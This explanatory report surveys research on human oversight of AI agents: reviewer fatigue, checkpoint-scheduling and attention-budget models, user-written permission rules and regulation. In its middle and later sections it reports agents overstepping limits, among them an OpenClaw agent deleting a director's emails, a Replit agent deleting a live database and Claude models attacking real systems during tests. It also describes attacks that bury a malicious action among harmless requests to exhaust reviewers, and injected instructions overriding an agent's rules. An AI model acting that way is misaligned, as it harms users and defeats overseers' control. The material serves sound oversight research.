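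Rotation moves people between overseeing an agent and doing the work themselves. A developer might review agents' code for part of the week and write code without agents for the rest. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people became better at noticing an automated system's failures after doing its task by hand for a while. This is direct evidence that a period of manual work can restore attention. But the participants were watching engine instruments, and nobody has shown that the benefit is as large for people who review code or research.

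Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve expertise over a longer period. The colonoscopy study suggests that doctors' skills can fade, but it didn't test whether occasional unaided work prevents this. Practice also reduces the output the organisation gets from the agent. The large gap between beginners and advanced programmers in finding silent defects suggests that practice could still be worthwhile, at least for people who review important work.

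Mitchell and colleagues also propose that the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions in context. Of their proposals, this comes closest to asking rarely about larger pieces of work. It would help when a command looks harmless only because the reviewer has forgotten an earlier step. But they support it with an anonymous website on coding practices and the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who didn't compare batches with single actions. The idea is sensible, but it has less evidence than friction or rotation.

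Mitchell and colleagues would plant known errors in the agent's work, as Hsu and colleagues propose for banks. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A reviewer who missed a planted error could take a break, change tasks or get more training, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

### Will people adapt, or stop being needed?

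Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the harm to people's thinking is modest and that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise and keep track of. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.

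*Looks Fine to Me* suggests that people can improve within an hour or so if someone shows them what they missed. People rarely get that feedback in ordinary work, because a silent defect may cause trouble months after the review, or nobody may ever trace the trouble back to the defect. Whether people adapt will therefore depend more on how often they learn that they approved something wrong than on how long they have used agents.

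The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their remedies are changes to the software. But they argue that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can make up for a reviewer who is tired or lacks the expertise for the job. The last Magentic-UI study supports their argument, because better-organised evidence made people faster and more confident but didn't help them catch more wrong answers.

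The third objection is that agents will become so reliably aligned with what people want that nobody will need to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on future advances, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also think some failures are unavoidable in a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs.

Mitchell and colleagues see a further problem if companies train agents on users' approvals. A tired reviewer may approve work because the summary sounds confident and is easy to skim. If training counts that approval as a success, the agent learns to write more such summaries, which makes the next review worse. They present this loop as a possibility and don't document a case of it. They say companies should train on approvals only if they check those approvals against a separate measure of how well people are reviewing. Companies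 could get that measure by planting errors and counting how many reviewers catch.

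## Calculating when an agent should stop for a person

People catch more mistakes when they have a reason to look, and fewer after a long run of harmless requests. Most agents don't adjust for either effect, because they stop at fixed points or whenever the model decides to. Researchers have begun to calculate when an agent should stop. One method places checkpoints where they save the user the most time, and another limits requests so that the reviewer stays alert enough to catch the dangerous ones.

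### Placing checkpoints to save time

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) began the work in *When Should Users Check?* by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking a hotel. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

Most participants dealt with errors in the same way. They checked whether the final screen showed what they wanted. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by looking through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then corrected the agent and waited while it redid the work from that step onward. Checking less often means fewer confirmations, but it leaves more steps to search and more work to repeat when there is an error.

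The researchers' model gives each of these activities a time cost. It treats a task as a series of N steps, each with its own probability of success, and assumes that one error spoils every later step. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is T[i, j]:

T[i, j] = confirm + P(no error) × V[j] + the sum, over each step m from i+1 to j, of P(first error at m) × (diagnose + correct + redo + V[m−1])

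V[j] is the expected time from step j onward if the user chooses the best next checkpoint, so it is the smallest value of T[j, k] over all later steps k. At the end of the task, V is zero.

Confirming always takes the user some effort. If every step since i was right, the calculation continues from j. If the first error was at step m, the user inspects steps i+1 to m and corrects step m. The agent then redoes steps m to j. The steps before m now count as verified, so the calculation continues from m−1.

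A computer can find the best schedule of checks by working backward from the last step, which always has a check after it. Zhou and colleagues leave out correction time when placing checks. Every error needs one correction wherever the checks fall, so correction time doesn't affect which schedule is best.

### A five-step example

In the paper's example, the five steps have success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. A confirmation takes one unit of time, and so does diagnosing or redoing a single step.

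Suppose a user has verified the first four steps. Checking step 5 takes one unit. There is a 0.15 chance that the step is wrong, in which case diagnosing and redoing it takes two more units and the user has to check it again. The expected total is therefore V[4] = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V[4]), which gives V[4] = 1.3 / 0.85, or about 1.53.

A user who has verified three steps can check after step 4 or wait until step 5. The equation gives 2.96 units for the first option and 2.39 for the second, so waiting is better. Repeating this back to the beginning gives the full set of values, with the best choice in each row in bold:

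| Steps verified so far | Check after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |
| 1 | – | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| 1 and 2 | – | – | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
| 1 to 3 | – | – | – | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| 1 to 4 | – | – | – | – | **1.53** |

The best first check comes after step 2, once the agent has finished the two least reliable steps. If both are right, the user can leave the agent alone until the end. If step 1 is right but step 2 is wrong, the agent redoes step 2 and the next check comes after step 3. This schedule takes about 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end.

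The answer depends heavily on whose time counts. Redoing a step takes the agent's time, but the model counts it as time the user spends waiting. If the user does other work in the meantime and loses no time when steps are redone, a single check at the end is best under the same equation. The example also assumes that a corrected step is as likely to fail as before, although Zhou and colleagues describe how a system could update the probabilities during a task.

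In the simulations, the model placed more checkpoints where unreliable steps were clustered and spaced them further apart when confirmations were slower. For a 16-step task, it placed a check after nearly every step when each step had a 70% chance of success, but only one check, at the end, when each had a 99% chance.

### Testing the schedule with people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did every task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. Time fell by about 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Afterward, 39 people (81%) preferred the intermediate checkpoints and seven preferred checking at the end.

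Checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early but by only 2% when the mistake came in the middle, and they made the task 4.5% longer when it came late. Most of the saving came from repeating less work, since people spent 78% of their time waiting for the agent to act. The result is therefore most relevant to someone who stays at the screen.

The average also appears to cover only runs that contained an error. At the success rates the researchers used, about a third of real runs would have no error, and an intermediate check would only slow them down. Other runs would contain several errors, which should make checkpoints more useful.

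The participants didn't try any other schedule of intermediate checks, but the researchers simulated schedules that placed checks at random. The best of these were only slightly slower than the model's schedule. Getting the number of checks roughly right may therefore matter more than choosing their exact positions.

The success rates, from 87.5% to 93% per step, came from the researchers' own runs of agents that made many mistakes. A more reliable agent needs fewer checks per step, but people also give it longer jobs. At a 99% success rate per step, an agent finishes 16 steps without an error about 85% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

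A more serious weakness is the model's assumption that people always recognise an error when they check. In the researchers' first study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed only 39% of silent defects. Missing an error at a checkpoint can do harm, because the user will treat all the earlier steps as verified and start any later diagnosis in the wrong place.

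### Treating attention as a budget

Human fallibility is the starting point of Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, which models approval gates for single actions. An automated guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run without asking, and the rest go to a person. Turan assigns these costs to the guard's choices:

| Correct label for the action | Cost of running it without asking | Cost of asking a person |
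|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these penalties, if an action is either safe or one that should be blocked, asking has a lower expected penalty than letting it run whenever the chance that it should be blocked is above 2%. At 2%, the expected penalty for letting it run is 2% of 50, or 1, the same as the penalty for asking. On Turan's test set, the policy with the lowest penalty was to ask about almost every action. To miss no dangerous actions, the guard had to stop nearly all the safe ones too.

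That calculation assumes a reviewer who never tires. Turan then makes the reviewer's reliability, r, depend on l, the number of requests they have already handled:

r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they start to tire. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the minimum reliability, r_min, at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Their reliability falls to 60% by request 45 and to 20% by request 65, and it never recovers.

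In this model, danger gets through either because the guard doesn't ask or because a tired reviewer approves. Asking more often reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. Turan varied the guard's threshold to find the rate of asking that let through the least danger:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard sends everything |
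|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As the guard asks more often, safety rises to a peak and then declines, a pattern Turan calls an inverted U. The results count every dangerous action equally, so the cost table has no effect on them.

An attacker could exploit the decline by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. With a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. Sending fewer actions to the reviewer delays the attack but doesn't prevent it. With a guard that sent 26%, the attack began to work after about 100 harmless actions.

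Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues had already modelled a tiring reviewer in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), and Turan doesn't claim the idea as new. They trained a system to divide image-classification work between an AI and a person whose accuracy changes with workload. Their simulated person improves during a warm-up, then tires, and starts each session fresh. The system did better than methods that assume constant human accuracy, but this result, like Turan's, depends on invented fatigue curves.

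Turan's numbers come from a simulation on 125 actions that Turan alone labelled. The set is deliberately hard, and 83 of the actions count as dangerous, a far larger share than in ordinary work. Turan says that the simulation produces the inverted U because of the fatigue it assumes in reviewers, and that only a study of real reviewers could establish it.

The mix and order of requests also matter. Harmless requests make review less effective by using up attention that a later dangerous one would have received. Sending one more dangerous action for review can't by itself make things worse, because even a tired reviewer catches some dangerous actions.

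### Trying the model on measured people

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, in which the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5%, offers a rough test of Turan's assumptions. Turan's reviewer loses 80% of their reliability as they tire, which is plausible given that the testers lost about 70%. The assumed starting level is implausibly high, because even when completely exhausted, Turan's reviewer catches 20%, more than the testers did when they were fresh.

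Take the developer from earlier who answers 2,000 prompts, two of them for dangerous commands. Suppose that they catch 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, and that the dangerous ones could come at any point. If the system could remove harmless prompts and keep both dangerous ones, the results would be:

| Prompts shown | Share of dangerous commands caught | Share let through |
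|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.3% | 94.7% |
| 320 | 6.9% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 17% | 83% |

Cutting the prompts from 2,000 to 320, as sandboxing might, hardly helps, because most of them still reach a tired reviewer. A filter that cuts them to 50 more than triples the share of dangerous commands the developer catches, but five in six still get through. In practice, the filter would also remove some dangerous commands. It could remove more than two-thirds of them before the developer caught fewer than by reviewing all 2,000 prompts, though nobody would see the removed commands unless another check blocked them.

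Rest might work as well as filtering. If the developer answered the 2,000 prompts in 40 sessions of 50 and recovered fully between sessions, they would also catch 17%. Nobody has measured how quickly people recover from approving an agent's commands, although the students in the app-store experiment were more careful after at least a day without warnings.

Fewer prompts help most when the reviewer is already good at catching threats. Players in Wauters' game, who expected threats, caught about two-thirds of them, so preserving the attention of reviewers like them could prevent a lot of harm. For reviewers like Anthropic's testers, it would be more useful to improve what they know and what the prompt shows them.

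### Disagreement over what counts as risky

A guard also has to identify dangerous actions, and people don't always agree on which those are. To estimate how much they differ, Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions as three reviewers: a cautious one, a pragmatic one and one who followed compliance rules strictly. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time.

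A model played the characters in these disagreements, so real people may differ more or less than they did. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) used three human annotators, who read the same 56-action record of an agent fixing a bug and marked where someone should have made it pause, reconsider or explain what was unclear. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and there was no action that all three marked. Their agreement on where to step in was barely better than chance. One annotator had first marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification and had to start again with clearer instructions.

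That is one short record, and the agent eventually fixed the bug, so there may have been no obviously right moment to interrupt. People agree much more when they have detailed rules and a narrower question. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), trained experts with written guidelines reached a kappa of 0.82 on which of an agent's steps were harmful. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two professionals judged the actions of phone-operating agents under a written safety protocol and agreed on 85% of the 40 borderline cases, with a kappa of about 0.75.

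The studies used different material, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that judgments about whether a step is harmful under given rules are more stable than judgments about whether someone should interrupt at that moment. Teams that write down their rules in advance, for example by kind of consequence, should get more consistent decisions from people and automated guards. But written rules can't remove differences in how much risk people will accept, and a guard trained on one person's labels will reproduce that person's risk tolerance.

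### When saving time and avoiding harm conflict

The two models can place stops at different points in the same task. Suppose that step 3 of the five-step example, the most reliable step, permanently deletes old customer records. The time-saving schedule checks after steps 2 and 5, so the user would discover a wrong deletion too late to reverse it. An approval gate would stop the agent before step 3, however reliable that step was. If steps 1 and 2 only draft text, a gate could let them run, even though they are the most likely to waste the user's time.

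Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit. They suggest including financial and other risks in the cost of an error, and requiring a check for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) combines the two aims in one rule for when a junior agent should pass a task to a more senior one. The agent passes it on when its estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold:

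threshold = senior's reliability − (cost of asking / cost of an error) + (cost of finishing alone / cost of an error)

Near the end of a task, finishing alone carries almost no penalty beyond the risk of an error. If the senior is right 90% of the time, asking has a penalty of 5 and an error has a penalty of 100, the junior should ask when it is less than 85% sure. If the error penalty is only 10, the threshold drops to 40%. If the error penalty is 100 but the senior is right only half the time, the threshold is 45%. The junior should therefore ask more often when errors are more serious or the senior is more reliable.

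The rule is simple because it compares asking now with never asking, and ignores the option of asking later. It also requires an estimate of the harm from each error, which is easy to make for ten minutes of repeated work but much harder for a leaked password.

A system can use both kinds of stop, but both need the same person's attention. A reviewer who has just confirmed 30 harmless drafts to save time may be less careful when the deletion comes up, so it makes sense to reserve attention for the harmful actions first and use what remains to save time. Researchers who study how to monitor AI models that might deliberately misbehave face a similar problem, because they also assume people can audit only a small share of what a model does.

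### Several agents sharing one person

The calculations so far have assumed one agent. When several agents share a person, a question from one delays the answer to another. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model agents that each lack a piece of information. In every period, an agent can search existing records for it or do work that doesn't depend on it. The agent can also submit a question and keep working or searching while it waits. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time.

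At some point, asking a person becomes better than searching the records again, because each failed search makes it more likely that the answer isn't there. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and that a search finds it half the time if they do. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three.

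An agent's own uncertainty isn't enough to determine when it should stop for a person. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits. Which question the person should answer first also depends on the other questions waiting, so agents can't find the best order by each scoring its own question.

Computing the exact solution becomes impractical for more than a few tasks. Wang and colleagues approximate it by solving the problem for each pair of tasks and estimating how much the two delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask a person.

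This could help with the competing requests that Anthropic's employees described. But the model assumes that the person always answers correctly and never tires. It also needs a controller that has information about every agent's situation and the chances of a successful search.

### Learning when to ask

Agents don't always ask for help when they have good reason to. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with a persistent obstacle. In 98.6% of runs, the agents gathered enough evidence of the fault, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. Giving the agents a tool for passing the problem to a person reduced this wasted work, but encouraging them to use it risked handing over faults they could have fixed.

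Agents could also learn when to stop from past human interventions. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent and trained models to predict their interventions. People intervened at about one step in seven. The best model scored 0.30 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed interventions and false alarms. Predicting an intervention at every step would have scored 0.26, so the model had learned only a little about when people intervene.

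Users liked an agent that asked only when a model predicted they would step in. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier version. Most of the 16 had never used the earlier version, and the ratings don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

Predicting when people will intervene also doesn't show when they should. Guo and colleagues excluded users who never stepped in, because there was nothing to predict. A system that learned only from those users would never ask them anything, although some may have been missing mistakes.

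*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a prototype coding agent of the same name that adapts to one developer over time. The developer can set hard rules, such as never writing to a certain folder, and the software enforces these first. A statistical model then scores each remaining action using 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. High-scoring actions run silently, middle-scoring ones run but appear in a summary for later inspection, and low-scoring ones stop for the developer. Hedwig becomes less likely to ask about a minor file after the developer approves five changes to it, and more likely to ask about an important file after three denials.

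The researchers tested Hedwig on 11 operations, using invented histories for a cautious developer and a permissive one. Hedwig stopped to ask the cautious developer six times and the permissive one four times. An AI judge decided that four of the stops for the cautious developer were necessary and that none for the permissive one were. Claude Code, which was given written instructions describing the same preferences, made two of the four necessary stops for the cautious developer and no unnecessary stops for either.

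The comparison is only an illustration, because Shukla and colleagues ran each version once, gave Hedwig a history to learn from and haven't tested it in a user study. One learned weight is also puzzling. According to the paper's explanation of its numbers, the cautious developer's history made Hedwig more likely to approve risky types of change, even though that developer had rejected them. Either the explanation has the sign reversed, or the effect of those rejections was captured by the weights on other features, such as the count of past denials.

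A more basic problem, as Salerno and colleagues caution, is that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure instead of trust. Hedwig treats a developer who approves at least 90% of actions as wanting fewer interruptions. The average Claude Code user, with a 97% approval rate, would meet that cutoff. Fewer requests might help a tired developer concentrate, but the system would choose which requests to drop based partly on approvals the developer gave without reading.

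Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which could help it discount careless approvals, but nobody has shown that it can distinguish them from careful ones. Its hard rules offer more dependable protection. Hedwig won't learn to write to a folder the developer has placed off limits, however many times they click "approve".

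## Settling permissions before the agent starts

A rule that puts a folder off limits protects it even when the developer is tired, because the developer made the decision before the agent started. A user could also decide once that an agent may read files freely, must ask before spending money and may never delete anything, and the harness would apply those rules to every action. This would replace many hurried decisions with one careful one. But the user has to decide before knowing what the agent will try to do.

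### Rules about consequences

Most permission rules refer to commands, folders or tools, which suits programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) focuses on people with no software background, who may not know what a tool does from its technical name but know whether they want an agent to spend their money. Yan sorts actions by consequence into four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category.

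Such a rule applies across services. If the user chooses "ask" for spending, the agent must ask before it books a taxi or renews a subscription, even through a service the user hadn't thought of when setting the rule. Some actions fall into two categories. Emailing someone a bank statement, for example, involves reading private information and sending it. Yan's prototype applies the strictest matching rule, so a "never" for private information would block the email even if the user allowed sending.

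Software has to work out each tool's category. Yan's prototype sits between the agent and its tools and uses a language model to label each tool from its name, description and accepted inputs. Yan checked the labels on 100 tools not used to develop the prototype, some chosen because they were ambiguous. The model agreed with human labellers on the main kind of action for 90% of the tools, but matched their full set of action labels for only 69%.

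Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The prototype let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary stops to 7%, and it didn't help when the model was confident but wrong. The labels also describe what a tool can do in general, so a tool that can read or delete records gets the same label in both cases. Yan concludes that the labels aren't reliable enough to be a security boundary on their own.

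### What existing agents offer

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 and found three common ways for people to set limits. Many products combine them:

| Design | What a person decides | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on reach, including sandboxes | Which files, tools, networks or machines the agent can touch | 16 of 21 |
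| Approval during the run | Whether a particular action goes ahead | 15 of 21 |
| Written rules | What the agent may do, must ask about or may never do | 14 of 21 |

The survey relied on public documentation, so it may have missed some features. It also predates Anthropic's decision to make automated review the default in Claude Code.

Written rules vary widely in how strictly they are enforced. Of 14 rule mechanisms in the survey, five rely on the model to follow instructions it reads alongside its other input, such as the plain-English instruction files Claude Code and Cursor users write. If a web page or document contains a contrary instruction, the model may follow that instead. Other products use a separate program to check each action against the rules, so enforcement doesn't depend on how the model interprets them.

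The survey found that the easiest rules to write tend to have the weakest enforcement. Ordinary users write rules in plain language, developers write configuration files that software can enforce, and the strongest controls often require programming skills or administrator rights. People without technical training therefore get the least protection from the rules they write. A program that translated plain language into enforceable rules could help, but in one system the survey cites, a language model generated only about 71% of the needed rules.

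Limits on what an agent can reach are usually firmer. The weakest are checks inside the application, which a bug or manipulation of the model can defeat. An operating-system sandbox is harder to escape, and a separate virtual machine is harder still. Codex blocks most outside access by default, while Aider, another coding agent, has no sandbox.

These limits tend to loosen over time. Each time a user clicks "always allow", the agent gains a little more access, and few products show users how much access has accumulated or help them revoke it. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, which the survey traces to a sandbox configured too broadly. The agent was doing development work but had permission to change the live system. Permissions that expired at the end of each task would limit how much access builds up, although users would have to answer more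 prompts.

### Testing rules against approval and automated review

Yan's experiment, run in August 2026, compared user-written rules with two alternatives. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, including sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. Eleven actions were needed for the user's requests. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

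One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model had judged the actions in advance, allowing eight and leaving ten for the participant to decide. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach, so the model didn't block any itself. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four categories before the day began. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside the categories and ran automatically for this group.

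| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Permission prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between the actions and for their order, Yan found that user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% CI 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (95% CI 3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through, so the stricter groups weren't refusing everything.

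The rules saved little work. Setting them took about 31 seconds on average, which used up most of the time saved later. Participants with rules saw about seven fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but five of those seven were for the actions outside the categories, so the rules people chose for themselves removed only about two prompts per participant. The saving would grow over several days because users wouldn't have to set the rules again.

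### Why "ask" settled so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 chose "ask" for all four categories. Participants therefore still had to make most decisions during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, 199 went to participants, who approved 133. "Allow" rules let another 15 through, and "never" rules blocked the remaining 31.

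Participants with rules approved a larger share of the prompts they saw than the other groups did for every one of the seven actions:

| Action nobody had asked for | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
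| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompts, and they were probably the stricter ones. But this can't explain the whole difference. If we count actions blocked by a "never" rule as refusals and those let through by an "allow" rule as approvals, people with rules still allowed 60% of the overreach, compared with 40% for people who reviewed every action. Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons, but some may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk by setting a rule.

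Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Someone who didn't ask the agent to call the airport may still be glad that it offered. Yan's measure shows how often the agent went beyond its task, not how often it did harm. Even excluding the airport call, participants in the group with rules approved 61% of overreach prompts, compared with 32% in the group asked to review every action.

Broad categories make it hard to commit to "allow" or "never". Choosing "never" for all four categories would have blocked all seven cases of overreach, but also six of the 11 necessary actions. For deletion, "allow" would have let the agent destroy the old timesheet, while "never" would have stopped it from deleting a promotional email. A spending limit wouldn't have helped, because the airport ride the user needed cost $35, more than either of the unwanted purchases.

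Private information was an easier case, because none of the necessary actions required it. A "never" rule would have blocked two intrusions without blocking any necessary action. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and they then approved 32 of the 46 requests, giving the agent access it didn't need. Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because they couldn't have known that the day's work wouldn't require private data.

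Before participants started, Yan asked them all about two examples from each category, including whether an assistant should read their private messages without being asked to. Some participants in the rules group answered "never" to an example but set its category to "ask". They later approved the matching action in 24 of 56 such cases. They may have changed their minds once they saw a specific request, or the request may have seemed harmless in the middle of a task.

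Yan suggests showing users, before they choose "ask", some of the actions they will have to approve and how often they will be asked. The software could also learn narrower rules, such as letting the agent message a particular person after the user has approved several messages to that person. That would reduce prompts but, as with Hedwig, the software could be learning from careless approvals. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

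The experiment covered one scripted day with no real money or data at stake, and Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules. The result was similar among those assigned at random, though only 16 of them were in that group. The study also compared whole designs, so it can't show whether writing the rules caused people to approve more. It does show that giving people control over the rules doesn't guarantee that the agent will do less without their permission. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs.

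### Why approving every action worked better here

Participants in Yan's study who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, while testers in Anthropic's coding experiment caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, which were planted one per session. The simplest difference between the studies is length. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts in a study that took about 11 minutes, whereas the coding testers' catch rate was lowest after 50 or more prompts.

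Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the coding testers did badly even early on. Yan's prompts were also much easier to understand, since the consequence of "Read your private messages" is clear from the wording, while the consequence of a shell command may not be. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach, which often reminded participants that the assistant might do something they hadn't asked for. Their instructions also compared the job to supervising a new assistant, which gave them a reason to look for mistakes.

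People weren't stricter when a higher share of the requests was suspicious. In the group with automated review, seven of the ten prompts involved overreach, compared with seven of 18 for people who had to review every request. Yet the group with automated review approved a slightly larger share of the overreach. They knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, but every prompt looked the same and none explained why it was unsure.

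Yan's result therefore supports approving each action when the actions are few, have everyday consequences and are described plainly in the prompt. It doesn't show that people could keep this up for a month. Over a longer period, fatigue would probably weaken "ask" rules too, because they lead to the same prompts. Only the "never" rules would protect people without depending on anyone's attention, and they blocked 31 actions, about 13% of that group's overreach.

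### When instructions and access don't match

Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, thought she had settled her agent's permissions in advance by telling it to wait for her approval, but the software dropped that instruction. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks in testing before it deleted more than 200 messages from her real inbox.

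Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. She called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The press coverage all relies on her own posts, but these included screenshots of her orders to stop (Krebs on Security, 2026), and she had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure in her own field.

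The key decision was to let the agent delete emails, when it only needed to read them to suggest which to remove. With read-only access, the worst result of the agent losing her instruction would have been a poor list of suggestions. Weeks of testing in a small inbox could show that the agent followed the instruction, but not what it would do after losing it. Read-only access would have prevented deletions in an inbox of any size.

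Yue had trouble stopping the agent partly because of how she had set it up. In a case study on OpenClaw, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running emergency stop controls on a separate system that the agent can't alter.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases from cybersecurity tests in 2026 in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were instructed to attack what they were told was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

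Anthropic judged that its own models had behaved badly, because they discounted signs that the systems were real and continued recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they were doing. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported in August and September that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

A more cautious model might have stopped, but a closed network connection would have contained the model however it behaved. Requiring approval for each action would probably have done little good, since a tester who also believed that the targets were simulated would have had no reason to refuse. The people running the tests needed to set the boundary correctly before the first action.

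In both cases, what people told the agent about its limits didn't match what it could do. A mistake in the initial access can go unnoticed and affect the whole run, rather than the single action that a permission prompt covers. Someone should therefore test the limits before relying on them. A tester can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, and an email user can ask the agent to delete a dummy message and see whether the software blocks the deletion.

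### What rules and guidance ask for

Laws and official guidance generally require that people be able to control an AI system, but not that they approve everything it does. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that a person can oversee them, override or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or similar control. The article requires confirmation before anyone acts on a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two people must normally verify each match from those systems.

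Most coding agents probably aren't in the high-risk category, but an agent that rejects job applicants would be. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

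More detailed advice on agents came from an international meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors consider it impossible for people to approve each action as agents take on longer work, and ask instead for human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Singapore's own framework for agents lists four occasions for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set.

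The Singapore contributors, some of whom work for companies that sell agents, would also relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This makes sense if the evidence of reliability comes from independent checks of the agent's work and not just from a long record of approvals.

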